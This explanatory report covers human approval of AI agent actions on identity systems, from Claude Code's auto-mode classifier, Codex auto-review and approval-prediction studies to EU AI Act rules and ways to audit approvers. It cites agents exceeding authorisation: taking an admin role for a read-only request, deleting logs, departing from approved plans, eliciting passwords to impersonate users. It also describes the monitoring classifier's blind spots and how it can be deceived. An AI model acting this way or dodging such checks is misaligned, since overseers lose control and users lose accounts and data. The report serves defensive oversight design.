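Adding the second pass greatly reduces interruptions but misses more overreach. On 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's staff, the first pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and the two together blocked 0.4%. On the 52 real cases of overreach mentioned earlier, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. It could similarly misread "Take Dana off everything" as permission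 to delete her account.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. This keeps the agent from arguing for its own action and keeps hostile text in those results away from the classifier. It also removes information that matters for identity work. If an administrator writes "Dana has left" and the agent proposes to deactivate user-4821, the classifier can't check that the account belongs to the right Dana, because it doesn't see the search result that linked the name to the number.

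Some actions are off limits however the user phrases the request. According to Anthropic, the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Organisations can add their own hard denials, which for the help-desk agent should include resetting approvers' passwords and changing who approves its requests.

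Claude Code returns to manual approval after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. In unattended runs, where nobody can answer, it stops instead. This is a sensible use of human attention, because something has probably gone wrong in a session with that many blocks. But if the classifier wrongly allows a harmful grant, that mistake doesn't trigger a return to manual approval.

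According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November. Unattended runs and agents built with Anthropic's developer kit still started in manual mode, so a company that builds its own help-desk agent with the kit gets auto mode only if it selects it.

OpenAI's equivalent for Codex cut interruptions from 720 to 3 in an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 9,280 of the actions stayed within the agent's sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person, but the reviewing model approved 713 and refused 7. The agent found a safer alternative to four of the refused actions and stopped to ask the user about the other three. The user never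 sees the 713 approved actions, so a mistake among them gets no second check.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded the severity of any harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

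The comparison is encouraging, but it doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference. The percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 24 of them seriously harmful, and the safety systems flagged all 24. If they flagged 381 manual sessions in total and 1,000 automatic ones, the share of flagged sessions that were seriously harmful would be 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for automatic, even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. Users also chose their own mode, and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

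One of Anthropic's internal incidents closely resembles identity administration. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode's classifier caught the mismatch because it had access to both the request and the excessive role. Catching a problem would have been much harder in the earlier case of Noah, who said that Iris had approved his invitation.

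Outside researchers found much weaker results when instructions were vague. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code tasks that left the target, scope or risk unclear, and auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the user's authorization. Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since that test in April, but employees' requests to a help desk are vague in the same way. Attackers can also deceive classifiers into approving harmful actions.

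Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves, and this clearly applies to changes to a company's live directory. A classifier can reasonably decide whether adding a member to an ordinary group needs a person's approval, but a request for a temporary administrator role should go to Ruth for approval regardless of the classifier's output.

### Predicting what the approver would say

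Software could also learn from an approver's past answers and stop asking when it can predict the next one with confidence. Wu, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, using choices about sharing personal data. They asked 205 US adults to train an imagined assistant by deciding which data it could pass to various tools. For each item, participants could always share, share once, refuse once or always refuse.

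The prediction system gave a language model the person's earlier decisions, along with details such as age and attitude to privacy. The language model also took into account the most confident predictions from a second model, which looked for people who had made similar choices.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All requests, full history | 85.1% |
| The 25.9% of requests predicted with high confidence | 94.4% |
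| One to four earlier queries as history | 77.7% |
| No history | 66.9% |

Participants had allowed the request in 5,244 of the 7,563 test decisions, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 69.3%. The full system did clearly better, but the version without history did not. The full system also granted 15.2% of the requests that participants had refused.

Wu and colleagues used only "always" and "never" answers in the test, leaving out cases in which people wanted to be asked again. Those cases are probably the hardest to predict and the ones where a wrong guess would annoy people most. Accuracy was also low for some sensitive data, such as payment details (59.1%).

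A system that perfectly predicts someone's answer can still make a bad decision, because the person's answer may itself be wrong. Only 3.0% of participants never shared more than a task required. People may also have approved past requests at work because they were rushed or tired, as Salerno and colleagues' interviews suggested. Yan's participants approved about 40% of overreaching actions even when the assistant asked about every one, so their answers would also have been poor training data.

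Administrative decisions also depend less on personal preference. People are entitled to decide who gets their own phone number, so their preference largely settles that question. Whether Priya should become a Password Administrator depends on whether she is covering the desk and whether the company has a safer alternative. The software can't learn either of these from Marek's habit of saying yes. And if one request in 1,000 is wrong, a model that approves everything is 99.9% accurate but doesn't catch any of the wrong requests.

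A better use of past answers is to suggest rules. If Marek has approved 40 additions to the same group, the software can propose adding that group to the reviewed list, and an administrator can check what access it gives before agreeing. These rules should expire. Wang and colleagues warn that "always allow" choices steadily widen what agents may do, and found no production system with a principled way to narrow it.

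### Approving a plan instead of each step

The earlier office closure produced 390 requests for 30 employees. The agent could instead show one list with each employee's name, leaving date, accounts and groups. An administrator who spent 20 seconds on each person would finish in 10 minutes instead of almost two hours. The employee who was moving to another office would also be much easier to spot in a column of leaving dates.

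As noted earlier, Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but 3% of single requests. People may examine plans more closely, but the gap could also arise because a plan contains several steps, and someone who dislikes one may reject the whole plan. If people refused each step 3% of the time, independently of the others, they would reject 39% of plans with 16 steps, since 1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39.

Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to improve it. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) described going back and forth with agents over plans, asking why the agents had chosen a design and adding details. To show that reviewing plans is safer than reviewing single requests, researchers would have to plant harmful steps in both and compare how often reviewers catch them.

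Better presentation might help reviewers less than they think. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, another 2026 paper, tested an interface that showed a task's requirements and the assumptions an agent had made. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. The tasks involved answering questions, where mistakes are easier to correct than in a directory. A confident administrator who overlooked one name in a list of 30 could do more damage than one who felt unsure and checked again.

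An agent may also depart from its plan. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers relied heavily on the plan when they reviewed finished work, and treated it as a faithful account of what the agent had done. On an identity system, software should enforce the plan. The approval should list exact accounts and groups, and the gateway should check each call against that list before running it. "Remove access for everyone leaving Leeds" is too vague to enforce, because the agent would still decide whose access to remove.

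The gateway should also check the facts again just before each step. If one of the 30 employees accepts a new job in the company at noon, a plan approved at 9 a.m. shouldn't close that person's account at 2 p.m. The administrator needs to be able to remove one name without rejecting the other 29. Otherwise, an administrator with a small doubt will find it easiest to approve everything.

### Making mistakes easier to undo

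Besides using screening and plans to try to stop wrong actions, an organisation can reduce the harm from those that get through. This lowers L and can make asking for approval unnecessary. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents use drafts, dry runs, recycle-bin deletion and staged execution where possible, and that high-impact actions generally still require a preview or approval.

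The best evidence comes from coding agents. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the agent's workspace, records what changed and gives the record to a reviewing model. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them and otherwise restores the earlier state. In 102 tasks with an innocent-looking tool that secretly deleted or overwrote files, the agent caused harm in 71.6% with no approval step and in 7.8% with Caper. Caper wrongly blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks with a harmless tool.

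When the reviewing model had to predict a command's effects instead of observing them, it still prevented most of the harm but blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks. This result supports the reasoning behind Microsoft's report-only mode.

Undoing changes later was much less reliable, since it works only if someone notices the mistake and reverses it in time. In a rival design, the agent saw a summary of its changes after each command and had to reverse any bad ones itself. Harm remained in 35.3% of the tasks, mostly because the agent never reversed anything.

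Caper can restore files on its own machine, but it can't reverse changes to remote services, which include most companies' directories. An identity team therefore has to build recovery into each action.

The agent can deactivate a former employee's account and wait 30 days before deleting it. If it chose the wrong Dana, she will complain the next morning and get her account back. In Okta's earlier example, the agent does both in response to one prompt, which leaves no time for a complaint.

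Software can announce a change and make it a day later unless somebody objects. The notice should go to whoever would suffer from a mistake, such as the employee's manager, because an administrator who skims approval requests will probably skim notices too. A delay doesn't help an employee who is locked out now, and it is dangerous when an intruder is already signed in.

A group membership that expires after 90 days limits how long unneeded access lasts. But if every employee has to ask for it again each time, one request becomes four a year. Access that people need permanently should instead be assigned automatically, based on their job in the personnel records. Expiry is also weak protection for administrator roles, because an intruder who gains one can create another administrator within minutes.

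**Limiting batch size** reduces the damage one bad instruction can do. An agent that must stop after ten deactivations can't lock out 300 employees. A component outside the agent must keep the count across sessions.

All of these measures restore the directory more easily than they undo consequences outside it, such as copied files. An action is a good candidate for running without approval only if its effects outside the directory are also small.

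### What remains for the help desk

Suppose that under the earlier policy the help-desk agent asks for approval 200 times in a five-day week, and one approver answers all the requests, or 40 a day. The company would lose money on them, because in the illustration above asking stops saving money at 35 requests a day. The invented numbers below show which requests the remedies can remove.

| Action | Requests before | What changes | Requests left |
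|---|---|---|---|
| Reset a password | 90 | In 70 cases the agent sends a reset code to a phone the employee registered long ago | 20 |
| Remove an authenticator | 30 | Nothing | 30 |
| Add a user to an unlisted ordinary group | 40 | An administrator accepts suggested rules that cover 8; a classifier clears 22 more, which expire after 90 days | 10 |
| Deactivate an account | 15 | One plan covers a departing team of 12 | 4 |
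| Delete an account | 25 | One weekly list covers accounts deactivated at least 30 days earlier | 1 |
| **Total** | **200** | | **65** |

The policy denies role grants and edits to sign-in policies, so they don't appear here. If the company allows temporary roles, as Marek's does, requests for them still go to Ruth one by one. Renewals of expired group memberships would add a few requests in later weeks.

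The approver now answers 13 requests a day. If none of the 135 removed requests was harmful, the share of harmful requests among the rest rises from 0.1% to about 0.3%, and the break-even catch rate falls from 20% to about 6.5%. Asking would then be worthwhile even if the approver caught only 17% of harmful requests, but not if they caught 5%. Any harmful action among the 135 would run without a person seeing it, or appear only as one line in a longer list, so the company has to subtract any resulting loss from the benefit.

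Changing how password resets work eliminates the most approval requests. If the code goes to the real employee's phone, an impostor who calls the help desk gains nothing, so the agent can reset the password without asking. The agent must still ask for approval if someone recently changed the phone number, because an intruder could change the number and then request a reset.

Fifty of the 65 remaining requests concern people who have lost their usual proof of identity. Neither a classifier nor an approver looking at a screen can determine whether the caller is genuine, and past approvals don't help. A mistake may give an intruder the account within seconds, so before anyone approves the request, the help desk should call the employee back on a number from the personnel records or ask the employee's manager to confirm who is calling.

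## What do governments require of human approval, and how can an auditor test it?

Little of what governments have published on human approval binds a company that runs a help-desk agent. The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its oversight duties don't apply until December 2027 and probably won't cover an ordinary identity agent. Security agencies from five countries have published recommendations, and NIST is still working on its guidance. None of them sets a minimum catch rate, so auditors need their own ways to test whether approval works.

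### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Their providers, the companies that develop them or sell them under their own names, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
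- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action in advance. A system that acts alone might comply if a trained person monitors it and can stop it. An ask rule doesn't guarantee compliance either. If a prompt shows only "deactivate user-4821", the approver can refuse the action, but the prompt doesn't help them understand it.

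The duty on automation bias is also modest. It requires only awareness, and the earlier survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggests that awareness may change little. Article 26 adds that companies using high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in the work.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this check for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The two-person rule doesn't apply to an employee who unlocks an account with her face, because the Act distinguishes confirming a claimed identity from picking a person out of a crowd.

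### Would an identity agent count as high-risk?

The Act's high-risk class has two parts. One covers certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, and their safety components. The other covers the uses listed in Annex III. Identity administration isn't on that list, so an agent qualifies under Annex III only if its intended purpose matches one of the listed uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) help interpret the two closest uses, critical infrastructure and employment.

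For critical infrastructure, the Commission includes in the class only systems that directly protect against physical harm or damage, and only at organisations that a member state has formally identified as critical. A fire-alarm controller in a cloud data centre qualifies, but systems that manage trouble tickets and systems used solely for cybersecurity don't. An agent that resets passwords at a water company would therefore normally fall outside the class.

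The employment category in Annex III is less clear-cut. It covers AI systems intended to make decisions about the terms of a working relationship, promotion or dismissal, and systems that monitor or evaluate workers. The Commission excludes day-to-day operational decisions that don't materially change a worker's rights or obligations, and adding someone to "Finance-Read" looks like one of these.

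Deactivating an account can be much more serious, because it can end someone's work. In one of the European Commission's examples, an online tutoring platform scores self-employed tutors on ratings, completed lessons and punctuality. The system suspends a tutor's account for a month after three weeks of low scores, and deactivates it permanently if the low scores continue. The Commission treats this as ending the working relationship, so the system is high-risk. If an AI help-desk agent deactivated an account after the personnel department had dismissed someone, it would only be carrying out a decision made by people.

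Reading sign-in logs raises a similar question. The Commission excludes systems that employers use purely to protect property and company assets. That exclusion would cover a search for hijacked accounts, but if managers also used the results to see who started work late, the system would be monitoring workers. Software that scores employees on how likely they are to be insider threats is a harder case, because the draft lists employee risk profiling as an example of evaluating behaviour.

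A company can't avoid the high-risk class just by adding a human approver, because approval doesn't change what the system is for. It also can't avoid the class by splitting the work between agents. If one agent summarises sign-in times and another uses the summaries to rank people for redundancy, the Commission would assess the two agents together as a single system.

An ordinary help-desk agent therefore probably isn't high-risk, but this is an inference from a draft that doesn't cover identity administration. The European Commission also notes that its guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

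Companies whose agents do qualify have time to prepare. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved the starting date for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for systems tied to regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the amendment left the Act's core requirements unchanged. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension, because the new dates don't depend on when technical standards are ready.

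Systems in use before those dates come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Vendors often replace the model inside an agent, so a company would need to know whether a new model counts as a significant change.

### What the security agencies recommend

On 30 April 2026, the NSA (2026), the US National Security Agency, announced joint guidance with its Australian partner and others. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) has six authoring agencies, from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They recommend that:

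- the system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide when an action needs human approval
- agents carry out no high-impact action without prior approval
- organisations classify actions by likely impact, probability and reversibility
- requests to delete logs or audit records wait in quarantine until a person has reviewed them

One of the agencies' scenarios illustrates the reason for the rule about logs. An insider asks an agent to install a security patch on every device and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to. On an identity system, a similar request could erase the sign-in records that show who took over an account.

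The agencies list system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records as examples of actions that need a checkpoint, but they don't list role grants. A company that copied only these examples would repeat the gap in Okta's prompts, which cover most deletions but not additions to privileged groups. The agencies partly address this gap elsewhere by recommending that organisations prohibit agents from changing their own privileges.

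The agencies' more basic advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out an agent that resets passwords in a live directory, whether or not anyone approves the resets. The document also covers approval for high-stakes actions, so the agencies evidently expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks. Those organisations shouldn't cite the advice on approval as an endorsement of such use.

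### What NIST has published so far

NIST's work is at an earlier stage. In the February concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask the public how to bind an agent's identity to a person's when that person approves an action. They also ask how to make logs tamper-proof and ensure non-repudiation (evidence that prevents people from credibly denying what they did). The comment period closed on 2 April 2026. NIST plans to build examples from commercial products in its laboratory and publish a practice guide, which would be advice rather than a requirement.

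In its August post, *Back to the Future*, NIST warns against relying too heavily on approval. It argues that when people approve requests out of habit, as in the sign-in attacks described earlier, approval undermines the accountability it was meant to provide. NIST also warns that an agent could use elicitation to request a password and then impersonate its user. It points to approved "flight plans" for an agent's actions as one way to reduce the number of requests, but concedes that standards for the problem may not exist yet.

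The security agencies want a person to approve every high-impact action, while NIST wants people to approve fewer actions. A company can meet both demands on many systems because high-impact actions are rare there. On an identity system, high-impact actions can be routine, as password resets are. A company with many such actions can meet both demands only by making the actions safer, for example with the reset codes described earlier.

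### Who is responsible for a bad approval?

Suppose an impostor phones the help desk, the agent proposes to reset the finance director's password, and Marek approves. The log now lists him as the approver, and people disagree about how much that should count against him.

One reason to hold Marek responsible is that a named approver can explain to investigators what happened. The security agencies describe how, when several agents each handle part of a task, an error can emerge with no clear cause and no one to answer for it. Responsibility also gives Marek a reason to be careful and a way to resist pressure. If his manager tells him to hurry, he can refuse to put his name to a reset he hasn't checked. And if Marek could have called the director back but didn't bother, it would be unfair to blame only the software.

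The opposing case is that Marek may have had no real chance to judge the request. Perhaps it was his 40th of the day, the screen showed only an account number, and the company measured how quickly he answered. If so, his approval protects the company better than it protects the finance director. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", because the nearest human takes the blame for a failure of the whole system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The company also learns the wrong lesson, because it retrains or dismisses Marek and keeps the same screen, workload and targets.

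Each argument is right about some approvals, and which one applies depends largely on facts that a company can record. Marek should answer for the reset if he had the relevant information, enough time, the training to use them and the freedom to refuse. Otherwise, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the process. The AI Act is consistent with this for high-risk systems, since it makes providers and the companies that use their systems responsible for giving overseers what they need. A company should therefore name an owner for each ask rule as well as an approver for each request.

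### Planting a harmful request

An auditor can measure the catch rate directly by sending approvers requests that they ought to refuse. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. On an identity system, a test could run like this:

1. The auditor writes a request to add a dummy account to the payroll group, with a plausible reason.
2. The gateway sends it through the normal channel, so that it looks like any other request.
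3. The approver approves it, refuses it or lets it expire.
4. The gateway blocks the call whatever the answer, and then tells the approver that it was a test.

The dummy account should have no working sign-in, in case the block fails. Someone on the security team also needs to know about the test, so that an approver who rightly raises the alarm doesn't trigger a real investigation.

Some tests have to begin outside the software. A fraudulent password reset looks like a genuine one on the approver's screen, so a tester has to phone the help desk, posing as an employee who has agreed to take part, to see whether anyone calls the real employee back.

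An approver who refuses everything would pass every test that uses planted requests, so the auditor also has to check how often the same approvers refuse legitimate ones. The auditor should count expired requests separately, because the approver may never have seen them.

Small samples seriously limit how precisely an auditor can measure the catch rate. If approvers refuse 12 of 30 planted requests, the measured rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 58%. In the earlier password example, asking was better than denying above a catch rate of about 44%, so this result couldn't show which was better. Narrowing the margin to five percentage points either way would take about 370 tests. Testing one approver once a week would take seven years. Testing ten approvers weekly and pooling their results would take less than nine months, but could hide one very careless person.

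Testing also makes bad requests more common. In the earlier help-desk example, the approver received 65 requests a week, and about 0.3% were harmful. Planting one more each week raises the share of bad requests to about 1.8%, and people seem to catch more when they expect to find some. The measured catch rate therefore applies to a help desk that keeps running tests, and it may fall if the tests stop.

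Approvers should know that they will be tested, but not when, and the company should use the results mainly to improve screens and workloads. In Europe, an AI tool that evaluated approvers from their refusals and response times could itself count as high-risk because it would be monitoring workers' performance, even if the identity agent wasn't high-risk. A simple tally of test results wouldn't raise that problem, since it isn't an AI system.

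### Matching actions to approvals

Auditors can also look for actions that ran without a valid approval. They can check every action instead of a sample, and none should fail.

The auditor starts with the directory's own log and lists every change the agent made that needed approval under the policy in force at the time. Each change must match one approval with the same parameters, from an eligible person, that hadn't expired or been used before. Comparing only the totals can miss unapproved changes, because some approvals may never have led to a change. If the directory logged 52 such changes and the approval service recorded 50 approvals, at least two changes were made without approval, and there may be more.

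The comparison is reliable only if the logs are accurate. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that independent monitoring systems check agents' reports against system records. Even then, the auditor will miss changes that the agent made with Marek's own login, because the directory records them as his. A perfect match also doesn't show that anyone read the request.

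### Response times, workloads and reversals

Three other measures are easy to collect because the data already exist. They help an auditor decide where to look, but they don't measure the catch rate.

| Measure | Warning sign | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time from opening a request to answering it | Many approvals within two or three seconds | The approver may have checked the case beforehand, and a slow answer may only mean an interruption |
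| Requests per approver | One person answers most of them, or the number suddenly jumps | Five difficult requests can take more attention than 40 easy ones |
| Share of approvals later reversed | More reversals because the account, role or person was wrong | Mistakes that nobody noticed |

A string of three-second approvals is worth investigating, because volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study typically took about five times as long even with the shortest prompt. A minimum response time would be a poor remedy, because approvers could open the request and wait without reading it.

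Reversals are the easiest of the three to misread. A company that starts checking group memberships every month will find more mistakes and reverse more approvals, even if its approvers have become more careful. Removing temporary access on schedule isn't a sign of error, so the company has to record why it reversed each approval.

### What an approval record should contain

An auditor can't do most of these checks if the company stores only a name, a time and the word "approved". A useful record needs the following fields.

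| Field | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The exact action and parameters, and the version of the rule that held it | Whether the approval matches the change in the directory |
| What the approver's screen showed | Whether the approver could have spotted the problem |
| The agent, and the person whose task it was doing | Whether somebody approved their own request |
| The approver, their authority to approve and how they signed in | Whether the right person answered |
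| Whether a person or software chose the answer | Whether anyone exercised judgement |
| When the request was sent, opened, answered and carried out, and when the approval expired | Whether the approver had time, and whether the approval was still valid |
| The answer, the reason and any outside check, such as a phone call | What the decision rested on |
| The result, and any later reversal with its reason | Whether the action worked and whether it was a mistake |
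| The owner of the ask rule | Who answers for the design of the process |
| A mark for planted tests, hidden from the approver until afterwards | Which requests to leave out of the ordinary figures |

The AI Act requires one of these fields for remote biometric identification, where logs must identify the people who verified each match. For high-risk systems generally, Article 26 requires companies to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. That may be too short for an identity system, where a wrong group membership can go unnoticed through several quarterly access reviews. The company should keep an approval record for at least as long as the approved access lasts.

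Without a record of what was on the screen, nobody can tell whether Marek ignored a warning that the director's phone number had changed that morning or never saw one. A company may be tempted to leave out the screen contents because they take up the most storage.
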